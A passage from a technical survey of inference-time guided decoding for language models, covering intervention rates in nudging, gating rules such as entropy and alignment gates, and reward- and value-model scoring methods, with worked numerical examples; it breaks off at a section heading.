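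Pairs with a higher intervention rate tended to score lower. The correlation was statistically significant on the maths problems, TruthfulQA and the safety test XSTest. Gan and colleagues call this the intervention paradox and suggest that problems generally start when the guide writes more than 20% of the tokens.

With nine pairs per benchmark, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the three relationships are strong. But the nine pairs use only three guides. The Qwen guide had rates of 22% to 34% on these benchmarks with the Llama and Gemma base models, so the pattern may come largely from one unsuitable guide.

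The safety result is also hard to trust. The Llama guide with the Gemma base model scored 0.10 on a sample of 100 XSTest questions but 0.90 on the full test set. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the answers were presumably scored differently in the two runs.

### Does bad guidance call in more guidance?

Gan and colleagues explain the paradox as a cascade. When the base model is unsure at a difficult position, the guide may be just as unsure. If the guide writes a wrong token, the base model has to continue from text that makes little sense, and its confidence drops at later positions. Each drop triggers another intervention. In their illustration, one guide writes "+" where the sum needs "−", and the answer is wrong, with an intervention rate of 28%. With a better guide, the answer is right and the rate is 12%. If the cascade accounts for the whole difference, 16 of every 28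 interventions in the wrong answer were caused by earlier ones.

Hard questions could produce the same correlation without any cascade. Suppose guidance has no effect, and the base model is unsure at 10% of positions on easy questions and solves 80% of them, but is unsure at 30% of positions on hard questions and solves 20% of them. Answers with more interventions will then fail more often, even though the interventions did no harm. All nine pairs answered the same questions, but more of those questions are hard for a weaker base model, so a correlation across pairs could come from either question difficulty or a cascade.

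With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the Qwen guide wrote about 22% of the tokens on the maths problems and the Gemma guide about 15%. Decoding was greedy, so the base model wrote the same text with either guide until the first intervention. The difference in rate must therefore come from what the guides wrote, not from the difficulty of the questions. The guide's words may have lowered the base model's confidence because they were wrong, or only because their style was unfamiliar to it.

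Studies of models working without a guide give evidence about separate links of the cascade. *REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. Mean entropy was, on average, 112% higher for wrong answers, and it was higher on 88% of the 463 problems that had both right and wrong answers. So difficulty alone doesn't explain why uncertainty and failure go together. Wrong answers were also more uncertain on problems the model usually solved than on those it usually failed, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty were the explanation.

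This is still a correlation, and it matters whether the error or the uncertainty came first. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) located the first invalid step in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition problems. Another model labeled the steps, and people checked the labels. Entropy spiked at the first error and stayed higher in later invalid steps. The lasting rise fits a cascade, but the spike at the first error fits equally well with models going wrong where they are already unsure.

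*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested two models on AIME problems, including the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that entropy fell at similar rates during correct and incorrect solutions. The results are compatible, because entropy can start higher in wrong answers and still fall at the same rate. But a model that grows more confident as it goes wrong would trigger less and less guidance, when a cascade needs it to trigger more.

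Two experiments deliberately changed the prefix, which gives better evidence of cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model updated the total correctly, so starting from a wrong total didn't count against it. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the share of planted errors rose, although the task was no harder. Larger models were also affected, but models that reason before answering largely were not. Errors can therefore cause further errors, at least in models that answer directly.

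In the other experiment, *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let the model continue. The model's uncertainty, measured by the branching factor (roughly the number of plausible next tokens), jumped at once and then fell as the model wrote more. Foreign text can therefore cause uncertainty, but the effect fades, so one bad word probably can't sustain a long cascade unless more bad words follow. Random tokens are also much stranger than anything a guide would write.

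Each link in the cascade is plausible, but these experiments tested the links separately and without a guide. A direct test would copy the text up to the guide's first intervention, then add a harmful word to one copy and a helpful word to the other. The two words would need to be equally improbable to the base model, so that only their quality differed. If the cascade is real, the copy with the harmful word should have more low-confidence positions after that word. Gan and colleagues report no such experiment.

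### Correct answers that get buried

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, a later paper by the same researchers, proposed a different mechanism for base models that specialise in one field. Mathstral-7B, a maths model, solved 79.0% of grade-school problems on its own, but only 27.7% when BlendIn was used with Qwen3-8B as the guide. Of the wrong answers, 84.8% contained the correct number. In these cases, the model had solved the problem but kept writing, and the scoring rule picked up a later number.

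The paper's explanation, that the guide overrides the base model's stop token, can't fully account for the errors, because with Llama-3.1-8B as the guide 99.1% of outputs also continued past a stop token, and accuracy was still 76.1%. Accuracy evidently depends more on what the guide adds after the answer than on whether it adds anything. The stopping rule may also contribute. If only the guide can end an answer, as in the printed nudging algorithm, the base model's stop token has no effect, and a developer could fix that without changing the guide.

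Buried answers can occur without a cascade or a hard question. They could also raise the intervention rate if the base model is unsure how to continue a finished answer. According to the paper, the problem should be rare when both models are general-purpose, so it may explain little of the nine-pair study. But it shows that correct reasoning can still get a low score, and that a single decision at the end can cause harm.

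### What vocabulary overlap can't predict

Some pairs perform badly, but this does not seem to be because the guide suggests tokens the base model would never use. Gan and colleagues generated 100 tokens under guidance and counted how often the guide's token was among the base model's 50 most likely. They correlated this overlap with performance across the nine pairs. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to +0.05 on the six benchmarks, and none was close to significant. A stricter measure, which counted only the tokens making up 90% of the base model's probability, gave −0.35 to −0.07. The Qwen guide did badly with Llama despite high overlap, while the Gemma guide did well with low overlap.

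The result rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. With nine pairs, a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. Still, there is little reason to expect overlap to predict success, because it measures whether a token is plausible under the base model, and a plausible token can have a negative advantage.

### Why limiting interventions made things worse

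To prevent too much intervention, Gan and colleagues tried rejecting all guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%. Accuracy on the 100 maths problems fell for all four pairs they report.

| Guide and base model | Approximate intervention rate | Base alone | Nudging | Nudging with 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama | 22% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, Gemma | 23% | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
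| Gemma, Llama | 15% | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama, Gemma | 10% | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The pair in the last row averages 10%, so a cap of 15% should have had little effect, yet the pair lost nine points, more than any other. Because decoding was greedy, an answer could change only if the cap took effect, so it must have done so in at least nine of the 100 answers.

One likely reason is that most interventions come early in the answer, as *LLM Probability Concentration* found when it repeated the nudging experiment with Llama 3 models. An answer of 200 tokens with 20 interventions has an overall rate of 10%. But if ten of them fall within the first 40 tokens, the rate at that point is 25%, and a cap that checks the running rate will already have blocked the guide. The cap would then remove the opening words that set up the working, which nudging is meant to supply.

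The average can also hide large differences between questions. If 80 answers have a rate of 6% and 20 have a rate of 26%, the average is 10%, but the cap affects all of the second group. Nearly half of those 20 would have to change from right to wrong to produce the loss. The loss may also be partly due to chance, since a nine-point difference on 100 questions is not large, although all four pairs moved in the same direction.

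Gan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the guidance matters, not the quantity, but their result supports the more specific claim that the interventions removed by the cap were helpful on balance, even for the Qwen guide. Once the cap takes effect, the base model finishes alone, so the loss in accuracy measures the combined effect of the removed interventions. This is hard to reconcile with the cascade explanation, in which the later interventions in a bad pair mostly result from earlier mistakes. Some of the removed interventions may have been harmful, but a cap can't separate them from the helpful ones.

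### A warning about the pair

Measuring the intervention rate takes about a hundred questions and no answer key, because the decoder only counts how often the guide intervenes. Gan and colleagues suggest using the rate to spot incompatible models early. A developer choosing among several guides could reasonably start with those that intervene least, then check their accuracy.

The comparison is fair only when the base model, questions and threshold γ are the same. Raising γ increases the rate by definition. When Fei and colleagues varied it between 0.2 and 0.5, the guide wrote more of the text but scores stayed fairly steady, so a higher rate is not harmful in itself. The 20% line is approximate at best, since the Llama guide wrote 22.9% of the Gemma base model's tokens on the full XSTest set and the pair scored 0.90. A low rate doesn't guarantee good results either, and *Beyond Token-Level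 Guidance* argues that nobody can predict whether a guide suits a specialised model without testing the pair.

The intervention rate can't show whether a particular intervention helped, because it is the same for every intervention in the run. The Qwen guide wrote 23% of the Gemma base model's tokens on the maths problems, enough to trigger the warning, but it also raised accuracy from 32% to 54%. Discarding the guide's later words lowered accuracy by eight points.

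## Choosing where to intervene

A cap on interventions doesn't account for the effect of each one. A gate determines at each position whether to apply guidance. Nudging uses a simple gate, a threshold on top-1 probability, while other gates use different signals. Several papers from 2026 compare gates while keeping the guide the same, so their results show how much the choice of positions matters on its own.

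### What a gate does

A gate is a function g that takes the prefix s and returns 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The next token then comes from one of two distributions:

P_gated(v) = P′(v) if g(s) = 1, and P(v) if g(s) = 0

Here P is the base model's distribution and P′ is the guided one. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a method called Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA). The guide is a value model trained to estimate how good the finished answer will be. At open positions, it scores the base model's ten most likely tokens, and the decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(βV), where V is the estimated value and β is the guidance strength.

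Closed positions add nothing on average, so the performance-difference identity becomes:

J(guided) − J(base) = E_guided[Σ_t g(s_{t−1}) A(s_{t−1}; P′)]

A gate that opened only where A is positive could not lower the average score, because the sum would have no negative terms. It might still miss gains that need several guided tokens in a row. Estimating A requires rollouts, which take too long to run during decoding, so practical gates use signals that take less compute.

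If the value model were perfect, a gate would only save computing time. For a tilt by exact values, the average advantage is

A(s; P′) = Cov_P(V, e^{βV}) / E_P[e^{βV}]

and this is never negative, because e^{βV} rises with V. In the basketball example, "21", "So" and "17" have values of 0, 0.6 and 1, and a tilt with β = 1 raises the expected score from 0.38 to 0.55. So if guiding every token makes answers worse, the value estimates must be wrong in places, or they must measure something other than the final score.

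### Five ways to pick positions

Hu and colleagues compare five main rules. In the table, H_t is the base model's entropy at position t, D_t measures how far back the model's attention reaches, and p, w and τ are settings.

| Gate | Opens at position t when | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number between 0 and 1 is at most p | all positions matter equally |
| Position | t ≤ w | the opening words set the course of the answer |
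| Entropy | H_t > τ | guidance matters most where the base model is unsure |
| Entropy ratio | H_t / H_{t−1} > τ | a sudden rise in uncertainty marks a decision |
| Attention distance | D_{t−1} > τ | looking far back marks a new step or idea |

The random gate is a control that shows what a given intervention rate achieves when positions are chosen at random. The position gate is based on earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

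The basketball position has an entropy of 1.03, so an entropy gate with a threshold of 1.0 would open there, but nudging's gate, which opens when the top-1 probability is below 0.4, would not. When the top-1 probability is below 0.4, the entropy is always above 1.05, so the entropy gate opens everywhere nudging's gate does, and at other positions too.

The entropy ratio can behave very differently from entropy itself. If entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the ratio is 3, although the model is nearly certain both times. If entropy stays at 2.0 for several tokens, the ratio is only 1.

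Attention distance comes from the weights that a model assigns to earlier tokens when it processes a new one:

D_t = Σ_s a_{t,s} min(t − s, W)

Here a_{t,s} is the weight on the token at position s, and W limits the influence of very distant tokens. Suppose a token puts half its weight on the token just before it, 0.3 on the one before that, and 0.2 on a token 20 places back. With W = 10, the distance is 0.5 + 0.6 + 2, or 3.1. The gate runs before the next token exists, so the rule uses the distance for the latest token written. Hu and colleagues also tried the ratio of successive distances.

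### Which gate did best

The comparison used two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 100 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI safety test and 100 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers. Hu and colleagues varied each gate's setting to cover a range of intervention rates, so gates that intervene equally often can be compared.

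The entropy gate reached the highest scores and improved on the base model at nearly every intervention rate. The random gate did worse throughout, so intervening less often is not enough. The position gate was competitive on harmful requests at low intervention rates, but its scores soon levelled off, and they fell on ordinary instructions. The attention-based gates gave less consistent gains.

The position gate's results are mixed because high-entropy positions cluster near the start of the answer on harmful requests but are spread more evenly on ordinary instructions. On harmful requests, the position and entropy gates therefore open in many of the same places.

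Hu and colleagues then tested the entropy gate on models of up to 14 billion parameters and added TruthfulQA. The best scores usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Beyond that, scores stopped improving and sometimes fell. The best entropy threshold was usually close to 1.0, whatever the model or task, but the share of tokens above it varied and was higher on harmful requests, where the base models' predictions were less certain.

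Steering 80% of tokens is hardly sparse, and even 20% reaches the level at which Gan and colleagues suggest nudging starts to have problems. But the two rates measure different things, because nudging always inserts the guide's word when it intervenes, while a tilt often leaves the chosen token unchanged.

When Hu and colleagues steered every token and raised the guidance strength β, the scores of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions fell significantly. With the entropy gate, stronger guidance could still improve the scores. The researchers attribute the difference partly to errors in the value model, which fits the argument above that exact values would do no harm.

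The gate had a smaller benefit in a comparison scored by two judges, Skywork and GPT-4o. Skywork's scores have no fixed range, while GPT-4o graded answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model and judge | Harmful requests, every token | Harmful requests, gated | Ordinary instructions, every token | Ordinary instructions, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 12.86 | 12.66 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-4o | 8.11 | 8.17 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
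| Qwen3-4B, Skywork | 15.95 | 15.45 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o | 9.56 | 9.34 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 1.34 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o | 5.49 | 5.33 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

The gated version does better than steering every token in five of the six rows on ordinary instructions, but slightly worse in five of the six on harmful requests. GPT-4o's scores are a useful check because the Skywork judge is from the same series as the reward model used to train the guide, and the two may share preferences.

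The gate also saves a lot of computing time, because the value model scores nothing at closed positions. In most tests, steering about 20% of tokens matched the quality of writing eight complete answers and keeping the best. The saved computing time is a strong reason to use the gate, and its results on ordinary instructions are a reasonable one. On harmful requests, though, it gives roughly the same quality as steering every token.

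### What entropy leaves out

Entropy depends only on the base model's distribution, so it is the same whichever guide the developer attaches. At the basketball position the entropy is 1.03, and the gate opens both for a guide that writes "17", which has an effect of +0.62, and for one that writes "21", which has an effect of −0.38.

An entropy gate also misses errors that the base model makes with confidence. Suppose the base model adds the 39 girls and four boys, and gives the wrong total, "33", a probability of 0.97 and "43" a probability of 0.03. The entropy is 0.13, so a gate with a threshold of 1.0 stays closed. If the model finishes correctly 5% of the time after "33" and 85% of the time after "43", the value before the choice is 0.07 and the advantage of "43" is +0.78. A guide that can add would correct most of these answers, but the closed gate prevents it from intervening. Hu and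 colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later in the answer.

The opposite mistake is to open the gate when the choice of word doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the base model has finished the addition and gives "So", "Thus", "Hence" and "Therefore" a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is 1.39, so the gate opens. If the model finishes correctly 80% of the time after any of the four, every advantage is zero. Choosing among these words doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer, and a guide that writes something else could reduce it.

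Words like these probably account for many of the positions that an entropy gate flags. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) compared categories of tokens and found that logical connectives were the most likely to have high entropy at every threshold it used. Some choices between connectives matter, since writing "but" instead of "so" can reverse an argument, but entropy can be the same whether or not the choice matters.

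High entropy is common in correct answers too. Ding and colleagues collected 20 answers per maths problem, and the highest entropy at any token averaged 3.79 in wrong answers and 3.15 in right ones. Both figures are far above SIA's usual threshold of 1.0, so a gate with that threshold would open somewhere in most of the correct answers. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, the wrong one has the higher peak about 68% of the time. It has the higher mean entropy 75% of the time, but the mean isn't known until the answer is complete.

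Even so, entropy can locate useful positions when the guide is good. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the base model's token with a teacher's preferred token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2. The teacher had gone through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The replacements affected only 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the teacher's for one pair of models, came close for another, and improved substantially on the base model's for the rest. This success also depended on the teacher having better tokens to offer, and the paper describes learning which token to substitute as the remaining challenge.

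Guidance can do a lot of damage at the same positions where it can help a lot. *TIDE* (2026), a training method, ranks tokens by multiplying their entropy by a second score. Disturbing the top 5% lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%. A weak guide that intervenes at such positions could therefore do more harm than one that intervenes at random. The entropy factor also deliberately gives less weight to confident hallucinations. This makes sense for avoiding reinforcing them in training, but a gate built the same way would leave them uncorrected.

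### Combining uncertainty with need

Other gates measure whether the text needs the correction that the guide supplies. Three studies do this with activation steering, in which the guide adds a fixed vector to the base model's hidden state. Their effect sizes may not carry over to guidance that changes token probabilities. But the studies compare gates using the same vectors, so they show how much the choice of position matters.

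Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, apply steering to models that describe images and often mention objects that aren't there. Their gate calculates a risk score from the hidden state, which is high when the state has little in common with a direction associated with visual evidence. It opens when the risk exceeds a threshold, and uncertainty lowers that threshold:

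τ_eff = τ − w × e × |τ|

Here e is the entropy at the preceding step, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w controls how much e affects the threshold. With the paper's settings of τ = −0.094 and w = 0.5, the threshold falls to −0.141 when the model is very uncertain. A state with a risk of −0.12 therefore triggers a correction after an uncertain step but not after a confident one.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, 53.0% of captions mentioned an absent object. A gate with a fixed threshold cut this to 32.0% and opened at 21% of steps. Adding entropy cut it further, to 29.0%, but the gate then opened at 58% of steps. To separate the effects of when and how often the gate opens, Alvi and colleagues lowered the fixed threshold until the gate also opened at 58% of steps, and 30.5% of captions still mentioned an absent object. So half of the three-point improvement came from intervening more often. Alvi and colleagues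 call the remaining 1.5 points modest and don't give a confidence interval.

### Taking earlier tokens into account

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compares gates that all steer the same share of tokens. The simpler gate measures how closely the hidden state at the current token aligns with the wanted behaviour and opens where the alignment is lowest. It cannot distinguish a momentary dip from a long drift away from the target.

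Their trajectory-aware gate also keeps a running average of the shortfall. If e_t is the gap between the target alignment and the current one, the gate opens with probability

p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where ē_t = 0.8 ē_{t−1} + 0.2 e_t, roughly an average over the last five tokens. The settings were κ_p = 1.0 and κ_i = 0.2, and p₀ is adjustable so that the gate opens as often as intended. Suppose p₀ is 0.1 and the current shortfall is 0.3. If the running average is also a shortfall, of 0.4, the gate opens with probability 0.48. If recent text was ahead of the target by 0.4, the probability is 0.32.

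Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering the models to write less toxic text or to express fear or sadness. They compared the gates with a random gate and with gates based on SIA's entropy and entropy-ratio rules. With the tightest limits on steering, both alignment gates changed the behaviour two to three times as much as the entropy and random gates. On the emotion tasks, the trajectory-aware gate achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect while steering about half of the tokens.

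They also checked whether steering against toxicity made Gemma worse at following ordinary instructions. GPT-5-mini compared each steered answer with an unsteered one. A 50% preference means no difference. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Gate | Tokens steered | Steered answer preferred | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
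| No steering | 0% | – | 23.0 |
| Always open | 100% | 43.2% | 41.2 |
| Random | 50% | 50.1% | 30.2 |
| Entropy | 50% | 54.0% | 28.1 |
| Alignment, current token | 50% | 57.1% | 24.5 |
| Alignment, with history | 50% | 56.2% | 23.9 |

The comparison uses only SIA's entropy signal, without the value model, so it does not test SIA as a whole. The entropy gates were also at a disadvantage. Activation steering changes the hidden state before the model has computed its next-token distribution, so these gates had to use the entropy from one step earlier. The alignment gates had current information, and they measured the same property that the steering was meant to change.

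Taking history into account helped much less than responding to current alignment. In a separate test on toxicity, a gate that opened with constant probability reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. Responding to the current shortfall raised the reduction to 0.21, and adding the running average raised it to 0.24, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 over three runs. The small gain from history is unsurprising because, with the settings used, a persistent shortfall raises the probability of opening by only about 17% more than one that alternates with an equal surplus at every token. When the researchers steered Gemma towards fear, judges preferred the simpler gate's answers slightly more often at all three intervention rates in the results table, although the trajectory-aware gate produced more fluent text.

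Setting any of these gates properly requires a trial with guidance on, because steering changes the hidden states that the gate later reads. A threshold chosen on unguided text can therefore produce the wrong intervention rate. Eshraghi and colleagues calibrated each gate under active steering, and intervention rates on new prompts stayed within four percentage points of the target.

### Problems that need no correction

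A gate may also need to detect when an entire problem requires no guidance. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied unsolvable maths problems. Models often invent an answer to these instead of saying that they are unsolvable. The dataset had 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction.

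Xiros and colleagues trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden state. One predicts whether a problem is unsolvable, and the other whether the model will call it unsolvable. They then steered the model along the directions the probes found, separately and together, to encourage it to abstain. They tested this on 280 unsolvable problems and a control set of 280 solvable ones.

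Without a gate, strong steering along two of the three directions raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on the solvable problems from about 1% to roughly 60–80%. Testing only on unsolvable problems would have hidden this side effect, because every additional abstention there counts as a success.

The gate they added opens only at tokens where the first probe puts the probability that the problem is unsolvable above 50%. With this gate, steering still increased abstention on the unsolvable problems, and abstention on the solvable ones stayed low. The gate uses the hidden state at a single token, but the model computes that state from the whole prefix, so it can contain information about the problem. Next-token entropy is a poor substitute for the probe because it can be low at every digit of an invented answer.

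Given one solvable and one unsolvable example, the probe ranked them correctly only about 79% of the time for Qwen3-4B. The control set measures only whether the model attempted an answer, so it can't show whether gated steering affected accuracy.

Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern, with severe over-abstention that the gate largely removed. On Gemma4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the hidden states but not how often the models abstained, so the gate made no difference.

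## Scoring candidate tokens with reward and value models

Applying guidance at the right position doesn't help if the guide promotes the wrong token. Many guides score the candidate tokens with a reward model or a value model and apply the scores through an exponential tilt. The tilt is provably the best rule for one particular goal, but only with a score that is hard to compute, so practical methods differ mainly in the score they use in its place.

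### Where the exponential comes from

A developer who wants answers with a high reward r usually also wants to stay close to the base model, because the reward covers only part of what makes an answer good. The standard goal is to find the distribution Q over complete answers that maximises

E_Q[r] − (1/w) KL(Q‖P)

where P is the base model's distribution and w is the guidance strength. The larger w is, the less a departure from the base model costs. Now define the tilted distribution

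T(y) = P(y) exp(w r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of P(y) exp(w r(y)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = (1/w) [ln Z + ln(T(y)/P(y))]. If we put this into the goal, the P terms cancel and leave

(1/w) [ln Z − KL(Q‖T)]

Z does not depend on Q, and the divergence is zero if Q equals T and positive otherwise, so T is the only distribution that reaches the maximum.

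The optimal distribution trades off reward against closeness to the base model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that it can therefore favour an answer with a lower reward over one with a higher reward. If the base model gives one answer ten times the probability of another, the second overtakes the first only if its reward is higher by more than ln(10)/w, where w is the weight on the reward. At w = 1, this is about 2.3.

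### The score that makes the tilt optimal

The derivation concerns complete answers, but a decoder chooses tokens. Adding up T over every answer that starts with the prefix s and the token v gives the next-token rule:

T(v | s) ∝ P(v | s) × E[exp(w r) | the base model continues from s + v]

This is a tilt by exp(w S) if the score is

S(s + v) = (1/w) ln E[exp(w r) | the base model continues from s + v]

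*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a guidance method on this result, which it credits to earlier work. S differs from the value V, the plain average of r, because it averages exponentials and so gives good outcomes more weight than bad ones. S is close to V when w is small and approaches the best achievable reward as w grows.

In the basketball problem, "21", "So" and "17" have values of 0, 0.6 and 1. At w = 5, their optimal scores are 0, 0.90 and 1. Only the score for "So" differs from its value, because the outcome is still undecided after "So" and guidance can later steer the base model away from wrong continuations. An optimally guided model would succeed after "So" 99.6% of the time. Subtracting the penalty for its later departures from the base model, about 0.10, gives 0.90.

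Tilting by V gives "17" a probability of 0.82 and "So" 0.17, while tilting by S gives them 0.52 and 0.47. If one later choice determines whether an answer starting with "So" succeeds, and guidance also applies to that choice, both rules solve the problem about 99% of the time. However, the total KL divergence from the base model is 1.09 with V and 0.90 with S. Tilting by V changes the first token's distribution more than necessary because V doesn't account for the guidance applied to the later choice.

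Mudgal and colleagues prove that tilting by V is optimal for one token if the base model writes the rest, and they acknowledge that this goal is narrower than optimising the whole answer. V therefore suits a gate that opens once, while S suits guidance at every token, and neither is exact for a gate that opens now and then.

Zhou and colleagues show that in some simple problems, tilting by V at every token fails to maximise the reward or strays too far from the base model. On grade-school maths, their method was more accurate than Mudgal and colleagues' and had a lower KL divergence. On a path-finding puzzle, the two methods performed about equally well, so the difference between V and S doesn't always matter in practice.

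To estimate S, Zhou and colleagues train a model to predict the distribution of final scores. If answers are either right or wrong, the trained model only has to predict the success rate p, and S = (1/w) ln(1 − p + p eʷ). The same trained model therefore works at any strength w. To create the training data, the guided system writes each answer up to a random position and the base model finishes it. The trained model thus learns from prefixes that guidance produces, which can differ from those the base model writes alone.

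### Four ways to get a score

*ARGS* and the three methods after it use scores that are easier to obtain. *Collab* (2025) describes such scores as approximations to an optimal score that is unavailable in practice.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies a reward model for complete answers to unfinished text. Training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the score of the answer people preferred relative to the other. At each position, the decoder appends each of the base model's k most likely tokens to the prefix and scores the k results with the reward model. It then adds w times each score to that token's log-probability.

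ARGS raised the average reward of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B's answers by 19.56% over greedy decoding, although the same reward model guided and scored the answers. GPT-4 rated the guided answer as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons.

Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding trains a separate scorer to predict V from a prefix. In one version, the scorer learns from complete answers written by the base model, predicting each answer's final reward from every prefix. In the other, the scorer learns to make its estimate at each prefix match the average of its estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The real reward is used only at the end of the answer. This version can also learn from answers that the base model did not write. During decoding, the scorer evaluates all the candidate tokens in one call.

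Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a new base model needs new rollouts and a new scorer. Mudgal and colleagues report that the scorer's benefits carried over to a base model not used in its training, so retraining is not always necessary.

**Lookahead.** In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that V is the wrong score because an unguided model writes the continuations. They instead use a model already tuned for the wanted reward to continue from each candidate token, then score the result with a reward model. In the basketball example, continuations from an ideally tuned model would give "So" a score of 0.996, compared with 0.60 under V and 0.90 under S. A second version of the method handles models tuned for a different reward.

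Transfer Q applies its tilt to the tuned model's next-token probabilities, not the original model's, so the tuned model is the fair comparison for measuring the method's gains.

*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses an autoregressive reward model, which is a language model that scores an answer by summing the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. It trains on the same preference pairs as an ordinary reward model. During decoding, each new token takes one pass through the base model and one through the reward model.

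Xu and colleagues prove that, for complete answers, a reward in this form can guide the base model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could. The decoder, however, works one token at a time, multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalising. This does not account for how well the models will agree on later tokens, so the guided text only approximately follows the distribution in the proof.

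| Method | Score for a candidate token | Training | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Reward of the unfinished answer | Reward model on pairs of complete answers | k reward evaluations |
| Controlled decoding | Predicted value V | Prefix scorer on final rewards | One scorer call |
| Transfer Q | Reward after a tuned model continues | None if suitable models exist | k continuations and k reward evaluations |
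| GenARM | Log-probability from the reward model | Language model on pairs of complete answers | One reward-model pass |

Xu and colleagues timed three of these methods with a 7-billion-parameter base model and guide. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, ARGS took 7.7 and Transfer Q took 130.5. For each token, Transfer Q tried ten candidates and continued each for 20 tokens, which added 25,600 tokens per answer. The 20-token limit reduced the computation, but it meant the reward model was still scoring unfinished text.

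The computation added by scoring depends on the reward model's size relative to the base model, as well as on the number of calls. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates adds 47% to the computation for Llama-2-7B when the reward model is about a twentieth of its size. With the much smaller GPT2-large as the base model, the same scoring adds 4.3 times the base model's computation.

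### Why unfinished text gets the wrong score

Training a reward model on complete answers constrains only the scores it gives to complete answers. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can fit such data perfectly and still give arbitrary scores to prefixes. In their example, the model scores every prefix zero and gives the full reward only at the last token, so guidance with this model would have no effect until the answer was almost over.

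An arbitrary score can also do harm. Suppose the reward model can't check the sum in the basketball problem but has learned that complete answers are better than fragments. It gives 1 to "21" and "17", which could be complete answers, and −1 to the fragment "So". At w = 1, the tilt cuts the probability of "So" from 0.30 to 0.05 and raises that of "21" from 0.50 to 0.68. The expected score falls from 0.38 to 0.30, even though the reward model may score complete answers reasonably.

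The proof shows only that prefix scores can be arbitrary. In practice they often contain some useful information. When Rashid and colleagues scored summaries with a separate reward model, ARGS averaged 1.57, compared with −0.11 for unguided sampling. But when Xu and colleagues used ARGS on longer answers, it often produced gibberish. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a user asks for JavaScript code to convert 31 to binary, and ARGS writes a list of conversion exercises instead.

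Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. They cut both answers in a preference pair to the same length and label the opening of the preferred answer as the better one. Some labels are misleading because a bad answer can start well, but with enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how likely the first is to lead to the preferred answer. That likelihood depends on how the prefixes continue in the preference data, so it is not the value under the base model.

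PARGS scored 2.36 on summarisation, clearly above ARGS. On dialogue, the two methods scored −0.88 and −0.97, each with a standard error of about 0.19, so they did not differ measurably. Generating ten complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward scored 0.17, with a computational overhead of about nine times the base model's computation. On English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2. Both changes are smaller than the stated uncertainty in each score, about 3.5 points.

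Later work has largely accepted the criticism of full-answer reward models. Xu and colleagues raise it against ARGS, as do Hu and colleagues in their work on SIA, the gated method that scores candidates with a value model. GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS in 65% of comparisons and preferred ARGS in 26%. GenARM also roughly matched a model fine-tuned directly on the preference pairs, winning 48% of comparisons and losing 45%.

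### SIA's two training losses

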